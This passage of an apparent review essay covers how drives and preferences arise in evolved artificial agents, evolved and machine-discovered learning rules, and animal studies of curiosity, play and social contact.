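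In the Beach world, this last rule led to a gradual population collapse. Agents in the sea multiplied, but some strayed onto land, could not find their way back to water and died there. In one run, their bodies had nearly doubled the uneaten biomass on land by step 50,000. The sea could then support fewer and fewer agents, and the last one died around step 185,000.

Agents with a compass often escaped this fate. Their descendants evolved to walk inland, eat the biomass left by the dead and return to water. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining, and count it as having appeared when the loose biomass on land falls at least 10% from its peak. They ran each combination of world size and sensors four times, for up to two million steps:

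| World size | With compass: mining | With compass: extinct | No compass: mining | No compass: extinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Another 192 runs, in the 128 and 512 worlds, confirmed the pattern. Mining appeared about six times as often in the larger world, and about 35 times as often when agents had a compass.

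It is less clear why size helps. Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large world only averages out the chance differences among many small ones. They compared 4 runs of the 512 world, 16 of the 256 world and 64 of the 128 world, which kept total area and starting population equal. With a compass, mining appeared in every run of the largest world and in 15 of the 16 middle-sized runs, but only unreliably in the smallest. They conclude that large worlds have different dynamics.

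A large world would look more reliable in these counts even without any new dynamics. A 512 world made up of 16 separate 128 worlds would go extinct only if all 16 did, and mining in a few of them could be enough to reduce the total biomass on land by 10%. Bejjani and colleagues also suggest that large populations produce more mutations and that a locally successful type takes longer to spread, which preserves variety. Both explanations could be true.

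Results from other terrains suggest that the underlying rule might be simple. When agents had a compass, mining appeared in all four runs on an island and all four on an isthmus, but in only three of four beside a channel and two of four around a lake. An agent that keeps walking east or west always reaches water on the island and the isthmus, but no such rule works for the lake or the channel.

### Vision and attack

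A second set of experiments used an Ocean world, where agents could attack others on nearby squares and then eat what the dead had carried. Some agents could also see a 7 × 7 patch of their surroundings. In the 512 world, agents with vision spent 26% of their time moving and 53% eating, compared with 42% and 40% for those without it. The sighted agents seem to have evolved to find food by sight. Their populations averaged 16,345, compared with 7,323 for blind agents. This difference grew with the size of the world. Sighted populations were 1.3 times as large as blind ones in the 128 world and 2.8 times as large in the 1,024 world.

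Agents with vision also attacked less often but more accurately. In the 512 world they killed 0.75 agents per attack, compared with 0.38 for blind agents. Kills per attack are weak evidence of hunting, however, because blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where a single attack could kill several neighbours without any aiming. In the 128 world, blind agents killed slightly more per attack than sighted ones (0.85 against 0.78).

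When Bejjani and colleagues halved the damage of an attack, later populations grew larger and attacked less, and a smaller share of their attacks killed. Attacking evolved to the extent that it benefited the attacker, so this result gives no reason to think that competition produces a general drive for violence.

The foraging results were fairly robust to other changes. Starting with 128 or 8,192 agents made no significant difference to mining in the 256 world. Mining appeared in at least three of four runs for mutation sizes from 0.006 to about 0.08, but mutations of 0.003 were too small for agents to adapt, and mutations of 0.3 led to extinction. A view of 3 × 3 squares was hardly better than blindness, while a 9 × 9 view added little to 7 × 7. Agents with very small networks always died out in the 256 world but mined consistently in the 512 world.

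Complex-looking behaviour can evolve without a reward, provided the agents can sense what the behaviour depends on and the population survives long enough. It is harder to say whether these agents want anything. Other researchers have let the rewards change, which makes the agents' goals easier to inspect.

### Mothers that revise their children's rewards

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) simulated animals called Ents, which ate plants, mated and died of hunger or old age. Bailey set their initial rewards by hand: 0.3 for each unit of food, 1 for each offspring, 0.3 for each coin picked up and −1 for dying early. Coins had no use, so collecting them only wasted time and energy.

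Each Ent inherits its rewards from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward of each kind an Ent should have collected by a given age. If the mother has collected more coin reward than expected when she gives birth, she passes on a slightly higher reward for coins and a higher expectation. If she has collected less, she passes on lower ones. The same rule applies to every reward except the one for pain, which stays fixed.

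Bailey then made coins more and more plentiful. In earlier tests with fixed behaviour, 50 coins every ten seconds had been enough to kill every population, because the Ents spent too much time collecting. All the populations with fixed rewards died out in the new test too, whether or not they could learn. Learning makes an agent better at obtaining its reward even when that reward is harmful, so it only postponed the collapse, from about 5,000 seconds to about 7,900 when the supply rose quickly.

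When the rewards could change, 83% of populations survived the fast increase and 80% survived the slow one. The average reward for a coin fell from 0.3 to between 0.03 and 0.04, while the rewards for food and offspring stayed near their original values. Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer gave up food or mating for them.

The coin reward fell from the start, when coins were still scarce, so the later danger cannot explain the whole decline. Two other tests show that the rule does respond to the effects of coins. In the first, Bailey turned the coins into "vitamins", which supplied energy and made reproduction more likely, and the reward for them rose to its maximum of 1. The reward for ordinary food fell to 0.13 with strong vitamins and 0.04 with weak ones. In the second, Ents that had never encountered coins began with a coin reward of almost zero. It stayed there when the coins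 were useless and rose to 1 when they were vitamins.

With weak poison, the coin reward fell to 0.01 and three-quarters of populations survived, but strong poison killed all of them before their rewards had adapted. Under the fast increase, survival fell from 83% to 0% when the Ents' bodies could evolve as well.

Selection acts in this world because Ents that waste their lives on coins have fewer offspring, and so pass on fewer increases in the coin reward. But the process differs from natural selection. Mothers pass on changes that reflect their own experience, which is closer to cultural transmission than to random mutation. All the Ents also share one neural network, so a newborn's rewards don't shape its own behaviour separately, but contribute to what the whole population learns. Bailey describes the result as a majority vote. The weights can change, but the list of possible rewards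 is fixed.

### Rewards written by language models

*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) allows new kinds of reward to appear. Each member of the population is a reward function, written as a short computer program, together with an agent trained to maximise it. One language model, the Planner, assesses the population's progress, picks parents and describes a new goal. Another, the Mutator, writes the reward program for that goal. A new agent then learns from that reward alone.

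Every agent is tested on every reward in the population. A reward survives only if the agent trained on it scores higher on it than every other agent and higher than random behaviour. Suppose one reward is for running backwards and another is for jumping. If the runner scores 8 on running backwards and the jumper scores 3, the running reward survives. But if the runner also scores 5 on jumping and the jumper scores only 4, the jumping reward disappears, even though the jumper learned something.

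Bolouri and colleagues tried this on a card-handling task and three simulated bodies. The rewards led a simulated two-legged "cheetah" to run backward, crawl low and jump vertically again and again. In the card task, simple rewards for putting cards in order were replaced by ones that combined order with equal spacing or prime numbers. In one run, an agent trained on an arithmetic reward did so well on other rewards that it displaced several specialists. Variety returned when the language models proposed new goals.

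The final populations scored 0.38 on a measure of behavioural diversity, compared with 0.22 when the Mutator worked without a Planner. The measure is 0 if all agents have the same pattern of scores across the rewards. The choice of language model also had a large effect. In the card world, the strongest model tested scored 0.80, more than twice the weakest performer's score.

The resulting skills were useful for tasks that were chosen before the process began but not used in it. A controller that learned to switch between 15 of the trained agents beat agents trained from scratch for those tasks in 62% of comparisons, although it had half as much training on them.

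Habitats is further from natural selection than either of the ecological simulations. Its agents do not reproduce, compete for food or die of bad choices. A reward survives because it is learnable and produces an agent that no other in the population can beat at that task, so a liking for prime numbers can survive without helping any agent stay alive. New goals draw on what a language model has learned from human writing rather than arising from blind variation. Running backwards, for example, appeared after the Planner generated the goal "High-Speed Coordinated Backward Gallop". Habitats shows that software can supply a stream of varied goals, but gives little evidence about which goals survival would favour. Bolouri and colleagues say that their bounded worlds rule out any claim of unlimited open-ended evolution.

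### Evolved behaviour and evolved drives

The agents that mine the beach show some signs of a drive. They persist through long journeys, and because they can sense the resources they carry, the same network could send them inland when they have plenty of water and back when they run short. Their water level would then serve partly as a memory, because low water persists from one step to the next.

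But a fixed table of responses could do all of this. An agent low on water could turn until it faces west and then walk, which would bring it home without any representation of water as something to reach. If the only water were to the east, the agent would keep walking west until it died. Its descendants might evolve a new rule, but the agent itself couldn't discover one. It would also fail an outcome devaluation test like the one with rats and sucrose, because an agent that neither remembers nor learns can't find out that a familiar food has become harmful and act on that.

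Satiety would be easier to test, since it needs no memory. An evolved network could respond to food when the agent is hungry and ignore it when full. Bejjani and colleagues report averages for moving, eating and attacking, but do not separate hungry agents from full ones.

Ackley and Littman's agents come closer in one respect, because their inherited evaluations are separate from their learned actions. In principle, such an agent could find a new way to reach the plants if its old one stopped working. But its taste for plants can't depend on hunger the way a rat's taste for salt depends on sodium. A single-layer evaluation network adds up its inputs, so if getting closer to a plant improves the total for a starving agent, it also does so for a full one. The agent would have an inherited goal without the satiety expected of a drive. The if-then version could avoid this, because it can include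 a rule that applies only when energy is low, but we can't tell from survival times whether any evolved population used it that way.

A convincing experiment would begin with a population like Bejjani's, in which selection acts only through births and deaths. Its agents, however, would have memory and learn during their lives, as in some simulations of foraging bees. The researchers would then make many identical copies of one evolved agent, so that any difference between groups would come from the test.

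Experimenters would block one group's usual route to food or reverse its left and right commands. If these agents still sought food and learned another way to get it, a fixed response would not explain their behaviour. Another group would eat until it was full, and should then work less for food but not less for water.

A third group would take the devaluation test. These agents would learn a different action for each of two foods, and the researchers would then pair one food with a loss of energy, just as the rats' food was paired with illness. Agents with a drive should then avoid only the action that used to produce that food.

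These tests would show that an agent has a drive but not whether the drive evolved, because the agent might have learned to value food during its life. Researchers could transplant the inherited evaluation network into newborns with random action networks, and give other newborns a random evaluation network. If only the first group came to seek food, and did so less when full, the drive was probably built in by selection. Researchers could also test a population in which eating had no effect on reproduction, where the same preference should not reliably evolve.

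The result of the transplant could depend on when the network was taken. If Ackley and Littman were right about shielding, a network from early in evolution might teach a newborn to seek food, while one from millions of steps later might fail, even though the later agents were better at finding food.

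## How evolved learning rules create preferences

In Ackley and Littman's simulation, selection shaped what each agent found good, but the researchers wrote the rule by which it learned. Selection can also shape the learning rule, including how much one disappointing outcome lowers an estimate of value and whether a surprise about one thing changes the estimate for another. These details can give an animal a preference that is neither specified in its genes nor favoured by its rewards.

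### Bees that evolved to learn

In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) evolved learning rules in simulated bumblebees. A bee descended over a field of blue and yellow flowers, and at each step it either kept its heading or turned at random, depending on the colours it saw. It landed 100 times in its life, and its fitness was the average nectar per landing. One colour held 0.7 microlitres (µl) in every flower. The other held 1 µl in a fifth of its flowers and nothing in the rest. The colour with more nectar on average was chosen at random in each generation and switched once during every bee's life, so an inborn preference for either colour could not work for long.

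Each bee had 28 genes. Fifteen set up its small neural network at birth, and thirteen controlled how the network learned. No gene specified anything about risk, and the reward was simply the amount of nectar. Better foragers were more likely to become parents, and their offspring inherited mutated genes but nothing the parents had learned.

After 500 generations, five of the ten runs had produced bees that learned from nectar. In the other five, the bees had evolved only to avoid bare ground. Learning required about eight genes to all have the right values, and bees with just one or two wrong values still failed to learn.

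In the successful runs, the network changed only when the bee landed. The estimate V for the colour it had chosen moved towards the nectar found, r, roughly as in the first section's example, but by a fraction η (the learning rate) that evolved to about 0.8. The estimate for the other colour changed as well:

V(other) ← V(other) + η × [C × (r − V(chosen)) + D]

C spreads a surprise at one colour to the other. At every landing, a positive D raises the estimate of the neglected colour, which makes the bee explore, and a negative D lowers it, which keeps the bee on the same colour. C and D differed between runs, and some populations explored much more than others even though all had evolved under the same measure of fitness.

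Niv and colleagues then gave 200 evolved bees a new choice. Flowers of one colour always held 0.5 µl of nectar, while half the flowers of the other colour held 1 µl and the rest held nothing. The bees preferred the constant colour, although the averages were equal. Live bumblebees do the same. In experiments Leslie Real reported in 1991, about 85% of visits were to flowers that always held 2 µl, although the alternative held 6 µl a third of the time.

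The constant flower had also been the better one while the bees evolved, so they might have inherited a bias towards constancy. To check, Niv and colleagues evolved new populations in which both flower colours gave a constant amount of nectar, 0.8 µl for one and 0.3 µl for the other. These bees also avoided the variable flower, although neither they nor their ancestors had met one before the test.

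### Why fast learners avoid risk

Suppose that a safe flower always pays 1 and a risky one pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. The bee knows what the safe flower is worth, and it chooses the risky one with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(V − 1)))

where V is its current estimate for the risky flower. (The 2 is an arbitrary setting for how decisive the bee is.) If V were always 1, the bee would choose each flower half the time.

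A bee with a learning rate of 1 remembers only its last visit to each type of flower. If its last risky flower was empty, its estimate V of the risky type's value is 0 and its probability p of choosing that type is 0.12, so it takes 8.4 choices on average to try one again. If the flower was full, V is 2, p is 0.88, and it takes 1.1 choices on average. Both outcomes are equally common, so about one choice in 4.8, or 21%, is risky.

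For a bee with a learning rate of 0.1, an empty flower lowers V from 1 to only 0.9 and a full one raises it to only 1.1. The average waits are then 2.2 and 1.8 choices, which nearly cancel out. These are the long-run results for several learning rates, including a case where the risky flower is better on average:

| Learning rate | Risky visits if it pays 0 or 2 | Risky visits if it pays 0 or 2.4 |
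|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 27% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 56% |

The bee avoids risk because its underestimates last longer than its overestimates. When it overestimates a flower, it soon returns and corrects the error, but when it underestimates one, it stays away and learns nothing more about it. Niv and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions about how the bee chooses, any learning rate above zero produces this bias when the risky and safe options have the same average reward, and that a higher rate makes it stronger.

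In the last column, the bias reduces how much nectar the bee collects. A bee with a learning rate of 0.8 gets 1.06 µl per visit, but would get 1.2 µl if it always chose the risky flower. Fast learning helps when flowers change, though. If a flower that used to hold 0.8 µl now holds 0.3 µl, one visit lowers the fast learner's estimate to 0.4 µl and the slow learner's only to 0.75 µl.

Economists usually explain risk aversion with a utility function that flattens out, so that twice the nectar is worth less than twice as much. The simulated bees had no such function. Real bees might have one, and it could contribute to their risk aversion alongside the learning rule. Niv and colleagues suggest testing whether the individual bees that learn fastest also avoid risk the most.

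The same fast learning produced probability matching, in which an animal divides its choices in proportion to each option's odds of reward. When 80% of blue flowers and 20% of yellow ones were full, the evolved bees chose blue almost four times as often as yellow. Always choosing blue would have yielded 0.8 µl of nectar per visit, compared with 0.68 µl for a four-to-one split. These bees evolved and fed alone, so competition cannot explain their matching, although biologists had explained matching that way because foragers that all crowd onto the best flowers get less each. The bee's estimate for each colour swung between about 0 and 1. Whenever both estimates were low, the bee tried either colour, but blue was more likely to be full and so to attract the next few visits.

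### When selection favours boldness

Niv's bees never evolved the ability to learn if both colours were variable. In *Evolving Neuromodulatory Topologies for Reinforcement Learning-like Problems*, Soltoggio, Dürr and colleagues (2007) let evolution design the network's layout as well, and their bees handled a harder mix of constant and variable flowers within one lifetime.

Risk aversion is not the only preference that an evolved rule can produce. Homma and Takezawa (2024), in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, gave simulated agents two inherited learning rates, αp for good surprises and αn for bad ones. We can work out what this does to the estimate of a flower that pays 0 or 2. On average, the estimate settles where the two pulls balance:

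αp × (2 − V) = αn × V, so V = 2αp / (αp + αn)

If αp is 0.6 and αn is 0.2, V averages 1.5, and the risky flower looks better than a safe one that pays 1. If we swap the rates, V averages 0.5.

In tasks where the safer option gave more reward, αn evolved to between 0.63 and 0.93. In most tasks where the riskier option gave more, it evolved to below 0.25. Other agents faced four tasks in a lifetime. If at least one task favoured risk, these agents evolved, on average, to learn more from good surprises than from bad ones. They could still learn to be cautious in one task and take risks in another.

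Learning more from good surprises than from bad ones can also make an agent repeat its past choices more often than their results justify. People also repeat their choices too often. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2025) compared the adaptive value of two possible causes: unequal learning rates and a simple tendency to repeat. When Homma and Takezawa added a gene for simple repetition, the unequal learning rates still evolved.

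### What animals learn easily

An inherited learning rule can also make some associations easier to form than others. John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed this in *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning* (1966). Rats drank flavoured water from a spout, and each lick set off a light and a click. The researchers made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks, then tested the flavour separately from the light and click. The rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but not the light and click, while the shocked rats did the opposite. Both groups had experienced both kinds of cue before the illness or shock, so they must have differed in which one they associated with it.

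The usual explanation is that for the rats' ancestors, tastes predicted poisoning and sights and sounds predicted injury. This is hard to test in rats because nobody can rerun their evolution. Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens instead evolved fruit flies under different conditions, as they described in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (2014). Flies chose where to lay their eggs after experiencing quinine, a bitter chemical, paired with a colour or an odour. The researchers varied how reliable a guide each kind of pairing was, so that flies that learned from the reliable kind left more offspring. After 40 generations, populations for which odour had been reliable and colour unreliable were better at learning about odour and worse at learning about colour.

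This is strong evidence because the researchers controlled the cause. However, nobody can study the same flies further, as the evolved populations died out when Dunlap's laboratory closed during the pandemic, according to the laboratory's page *experimental evolution of cognition* (Cognition on the Wing).

A rat's aversion to a particular flavour is learned, since its genes don't specify that flavour. But its genes do predispose it to associate illness with flavours, so neither "innate" nor "learned" alone describes the origin of such a preference well.

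An animal can also direct inherited behaviour at an object it has learned to associate with a reward, even when this delays the reward. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) describes several cases from the work of Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows and advertising. They taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" in return for food. The pigs did this eagerly at first, but over weeks they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig could take about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. Making the pigs hungrier did not help. A raccoon with two coins rubbed them together and dipped them into the container without letting go, much as raccoons handle food.

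The Brelands called this instinctive drift. It is a problem for the idea that reward alone shapes behaviour, because the rooting and rubbing became more common even though they delayed the food. Nobody had rewarded the pigs for playing with coins, and their ancestors had never encountered any. A likely explanation is that the coins predicted food so well that the animals began to treat them as food, as we would expect from Berridge and Robinson's theory of incentive salience.

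### How new things become worth working for

Psychologists often call a secondary reward a conditioned reinforcer. John Wolfe studied an example in *Effectiveness of Token-Rewards for Chimpanzees* (1936). His chimpanzees learned to exchange poker chips for grapes at a vending machine, and then lifted a weighted lever to earn chips, even when they had to wait before spending them. They preferred a chip worth two grapes to a chip worth one, and they preferred either chip to a brass token that bought nothing. When one colour of chip bought food and another bought water, they tended to choose the colour that bought what they needed.

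That last result suggests the chimpanzees still wanted the chips as a way to get grapes. Getting a chip was an instrumental goal, although the chip could reinforce an action long before the grape arrived.

How much an animal values a reward can depend on learning. For *Instrumental Performance Following a Shift in Primary Motivation Depends on Incentive Learning* (1992), Bernard Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for food and then made them hungry. Hunger made them press more only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry. Likewise, rats trained while hungry kept pressing after they were full, unless they had already eaten the food while full. Balleine and Anthony Dickinson call this incentive learning, because the animal has to learn from experience how good an outcome is in a given state.

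An action of this kind can depend on an outdated estimate, so an animal can work for food it would not enjoy or fail to work for food it would enjoy. In contrast, the salt lever's attractiveness to the rats changed as soon as they needed sodium.

Habits, like the lever-pressing of the overtrained mice, can last even longer. But a habit alone is not an acquired drive, because a mouse with a drive would look for another way to get the drink if the lever disappeared.

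### Do learned motives become independent?

The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but often no longer depend on them. His examples include a former sailor who longs for the sea long after it stopped being his living, and a craftsman who takes care over his work even when careless work would sell just as well. He also cited rats that kept scratching at their ears after the irritant was gone and the skin was healthy.

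Most evidence on conditioned reinforcers counts against his view. In the 1930s B. F. Skinner found that rats would press a lever just to hear the click of a food dispenser, but stopped when food no longer followed the click. The learning rule from the first section gives the same result. If a ridge worth 5 now leads to nothing, and each visit removes a fifth of its remaining value, it is worth 4 after one visit and about 0.5 after ten.

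But how quickly a learned attraction fades depends on the learning rule. An animal with an αn of 0.2 loses half of an old attraction within four disappointments, while one with an αn of 0.02 needs 35. In 1942 the psychologist David McClelland suggested that Allport's independent motives might simply be slow to extinguish. The sailor's case has another weakness. The sea might always have offered him company and excitement as well as wages, and losing the wages would not remove the company or the excitement.

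Learned aversions can last much longer than learned attractions. In 1953 Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne reported on dogs that had learned to jump a barrier at a signal to avoid a shock. Many kept jumping for hundreds of trials after the shock was switched off. A dog that always jumps cannot discover that staying put is now safe, just as a bee that avoids the risky flower cannot discover that the flower is full. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) describes a more general feedback loop, in which a learner gives too much weight to its early experiences, which then bias its later learning. Two animals with the same genes could acquire different lasting dislikes in this way.

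Allport was right that people and animals continue to pursue or avoid things after the original reason has gone. His stronger claim, that the motive then sustains itself, has much less support. To establish it, researchers would have to remove the original reward and any substitutes, confirm that the individual had learned they were gone, and still find it seeking the same thing by new means. The examples of the dogs and the sailor do not meet that standard. The evidence from drug cues comes closer, but drugs act directly on the reward circuitry.

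### Learning rules discovered by machine

Engineers can also search for learning rules automatically. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind replaced the usual equations with a neural network called the meta-network. It takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets, and the agent adjusts its future choices and predictions towards them.

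The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. A large population of agents learns from it, each in its own environment. Gradient training then adjusts the meta-network so that agents do better after learning from it. This training replaces the mutation and selection that shaped the bees.

The search was also far larger. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, reports that agents lived for 20 million to 200 million steps, and that finding the best-known rule, Disco103, took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores. The rule is named after the 103 environments used in the search.

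Each agent also makes predictions to which the researchers assigned no meaning. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions carried information about upcoming large rewards and about how undecided the agent's future choices would be. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, an earlier project from 2020, had also left open what an agent should predict.

The discovered rules matched or beat the best existing ones on several sets of games, including some not used in the search. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning algorithms often transfer poorly, so this result is unusual.

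Researchers have begun to study how Disco103 behaves, but mostly to measure how well it learns. Luo (2026, *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*) tested it on long tasks, changing tasks, exploration and rewards of different sizes. In a simple catching game, agents still learned well when Luo multiplied every reward by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo kept erasing the rule's running memory of the agent's past learning, the agents no longer learned well from rewards that had been scaled down.

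*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) comes closest to a study of preferences. Luo and Li trained pairs of agents to cook together in a cramped simulated kitchen, then gave them unfamiliar partners. Agents trained with a standard rule written by people collided with or blocked their new partners 28% of the time and scored 3.0, while Disco103 agents did so 13% of the time and scored 10.0. The reward was the same, so the way of learning affected how the agents dealt with others, but the two systems also differed in their networks and in how they reused past experience. Fewer collisions also need not mean that an agent prefers to keep out of the way.

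Chance also matters. Gaspard found a rule with a much smaller search, then used it to train five new agents on the game Space Invaders. All five had the same rule and the same reward, but three scored between 271 and 284 while the other two scored 19 and 34.

No published study appears to have given Disco103 agents the bees' choice between a constant reward and a variable one with the same average. The experiment would take little work, because Oh and colleagues have released the finished rule. The bees' bias might be weaker in these agents, because they learn from batches that contain, in Gaspard's replication, 86 stored sequences of experience for every 10 new ones. An old win would therefore still influence the agent after a loss, as it does in a slow learner. But a rule whose predictions single out large rewards might make the variable option more attractive.

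## Curiosity, play and company, and how genes can specify them

A learned attraction usually fades once the reward stops. Curiosity, play and the wish for company are hard to explain as learned attractions, because animals explore, wrestle and huddle even when this has brought them no food or water. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) describes how play and exploration could not be explained by behaviourists and drive theorists, who held that reinforcement came from outside rewards or from the reduction of a drive. Psychologists now call behaviour intrinsically motivated when an animal or person does it out of interest, enjoyment or curiosity.

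The main rival explanation is secondary reinforcement. An animal might come to value exploring because it has often led to food, or staying near its mother because it has often led to milk.

### Working for a view

Harlow's monkeys kept returning to their unrewarded puzzles over many days, as Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) note in *To know or not to know*, a review of curiosity in animals. In a 1954 experiment, Robert Butler and Harlow found that monkeys in a dim enclosure would solve puzzles to open a door and look into the next room. According to Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, a textbook figure about the experiment, a toy train was a strong incentive and a bowl of fruit a weaker one. If the monkeys had valued the view because views predict food, the fruit should have been a stronger incentive than the train, unless fruit out of reach was merely frustrating.

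Rats will accept pain to explore. Warden's *Animal Motivation* collected experiments from Columbia University that measured the strength of a drive by putting an electrified grid between a rat and an incentive, then counting how often the rat crossed. Hungry rats crossed for food and thirsty rats for water. Henry Nissen found that rats also crossed to reach an unfamiliar maze with objects in it.

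Those rats could still have learned earlier in life that exploring leads to rewards. In 1954 A. K. Myers and Neal Miller tried to create a learned attraction of this kind by training hungry rats to run from one compartment to another for food. Later, when well fed, the same rats learned to press a bar to get into the second compartment. But untrained rats learned to do this too, so the chance to explore was apparently enough. *Seeking motivation and reward* cites other experiments in which rodents worked for access to places that contained no rewards. Laboratory rats eat from a hopper in their home cage, so exploring has seldom led them to food, and any learned attraction to it should have weakened.

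### Wanting to know in advance

An animal can also want information it cannot use. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, let two thirsty macaques choose between two coloured targets by looking at one. A few seconds later the monkey got a big or a small drink, with equal probability whichever target it had chosen. Before the drink came, one target produced a symbol that showed which size it would be, while the other produced a meaningless symbol.

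Within days, one monkey chose the informative target about 80% of the time and the other nearly always. The researchers then tested whether the monkeys wanted to know the size of the drink so that they could prepare their mouths for it. They added a second symbol that always revealed the size well before the drink arrived, so the monkeys were choosing only between knowing now and knowing slightly later. The monkeys still chose to know now. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices too.

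Ordinary temporal-difference learning does not explain this preference. Suppose the big drink is worth 1 and the small one 0.2. The meaningless symbol is then worth their average, 0.6. The informative target leads half the time to a symbol worth 1 and otherwise to one worth 0.2, so it is also worth 0.6.

Yet the 47 dopamine neurons that Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded typically fired more for the target that promised information. The same neurons also responded to news about the water. In the monkey whose choices varied, the difference in firing was larger on days when its preference was stronger (correlation 0.44).

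Secondary reinforcement might still explain the result if symbols that predict large rewards are disproportionately reinforcing. For example, if a symbol's reinforcing strength is the square of its value, the informative target scores 0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.52, while the other scores 0.6² = 0.36. A monkey that weighted symbols this way would choose the informative target without valuing information itself. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge that their experiment cannot exclude this. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* offers a related account of a follow-up task, in which monkeys preferred a target that always gave information to one that gave it half the time. In its model, animals enjoy looking forward to a reward they know is coming.

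Species may differ in whether they seek knowledge itself or only good news. Pigeons and starlings choose the informative option even when it yields a fifth as much food, according to Ajuwon and colleagues. But pigeons show no interest in a signal that only brings bad news, which fits a desire for good news better than a desire for knowledge. Rats prefer the informative option even when there is no conspicuous signal that food is coming. Goldfish show no preference, which suggests that ordinary conditioning isn't always enough to produce one. *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* (Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb, 2016) found that both motives influenced where monkeys looked.

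So the exploring rats are better evidence for a built-in curiosity than the monkeys are. The monkeys show that information can act on the same dopamine neurons as water, but they only wanted to know about a coming drink, so it is unclear how far this extends. *A neural network for information seeking* traces a circuit for that kind of information through the cortex and basal ganglia. It leaves open whether the circuit also makes animals seek other kinds, such as information about how to get the drink.

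### Play

Hunger makes an animal look for food but tends to stop it playing. *The Neurobiology of Behavior and Its Applicability for Animal Welfare* lists being well fed, comfortable and healthy among the conditions for play. Play isn't confined to mammals. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, mentions bumblebees that roll small balls without any external reward.

Most laboratory work on play concerns young rats, which wrestle and pin each other. People can imitate this by tickling a rat on the neck and shoulders, and the rat responds with ultrasonic calls that researchers associate with reward. *Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal* reports that rats with less experience of play responded to tickling as positively as other rats. This suggests that rats don't enjoy such contact only because earlier play led to something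 good, though the experiment didn't remove all friendly contact, so some learning could still be involved. Playing well with another rat may require practice.

The brain circuits show a similar division. According to *Toward a Neuroscientific Understanding of Play*, the frontal cortex adjusts a rat's moves to its partner, such as to the partner's rank, while the amygdala, hypothalamus and striatum affect how much the rat wants to play. Jaak Panksepp and colleagues found in the 1990s that rats whose cortex had been removed soon after birth still played, so the urge to play can't depend on anything the cortex has learned. In earlier simulations, agents that opened empty boxes for the sake of opening them were ready when food appeared, which suggests why selection might favour such an urge.

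### Company

In *Nature of Love*, Harlow (1958) took newborn monkeys from their mothers and gave each infant two substitutes, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. For some infants, only the wire mother supplied milk. They went to it to feed but spent far more of their time clinging to the cloth mother. This result contradicts the view, once held by many psychologists, that infants love their mothers because mothers feed them, which Simply Psychology's *Harry Harlow Monkey Experiments in Psychology* calls the "cupboard love" theory. If attachment came from feeding through secondary reinforcement, these infants would have become attached to the wire mother.

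Liu, Rahman and colleagues found cells in the mouse hypothalamus that regulate contact with other mice much as hunger neurons regulate eating (*A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, 2025; first reported in a preprint of the same name, 2023). In the experiments, female mice lived alone for up to five days and had ten-minute reunions with a former cagemate. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more contact it sought, and its interest declined as the reunion went on. Isolation did not make the mice more interested in objects, and isolated mice did not prefer a stranger to a familiar mouse, although curiosity might have led them to.

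One group of neurons became active when a mouse was alone and inactive when company arrived. Food deprivation and physical restraint did not activate them. When the researchers stimulated these neurons in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact but also avoided the chamber where they received the stimulation. Isolation thus seems unpleasant in the way hunger is. A second group of neurons became active at reunions and appeared to inhibit the first. Stimulating this group made reunited mice seek less contact, and they liked the chamber where it happened.

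Catherine Dulac, who led the research, compares the circuit to a "counter" in an interview with The Transmitter, *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, company would be another variable with a set point. The drive then responds to a deficit of contact rather than of food or water.

The counter seems to depend on touch. Mice that spent three days behind a perforated divider, where they could hear and smell their sisters, sought as much contact afterwards as mice that had been completely alone. Liu and colleagues then gave isolated mice a plastic tunnel lined with soft cloth. After 30 trips through it, the mice sought less contact with another mouse, whereas 30 trips through a bare tunnel made no difference. Running through the cloth-lined tunnel reduced activity in more than 90% of the isolation neurons and increased it in about 35% of the reunion neurons.

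The simplest explanation for the isolated mice's preference for the cloth tunnel is that soft touch is itself a primary reward. The mice had plenty of food, and the cloth supplied none. They might have learned to value soft contact while nursing as pups, but mice of another strain had also nursed and showed no preference for the tunnel, and Harlow's infant monkeys preferred a cloth that had never fed them.

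### The problem of the missing address

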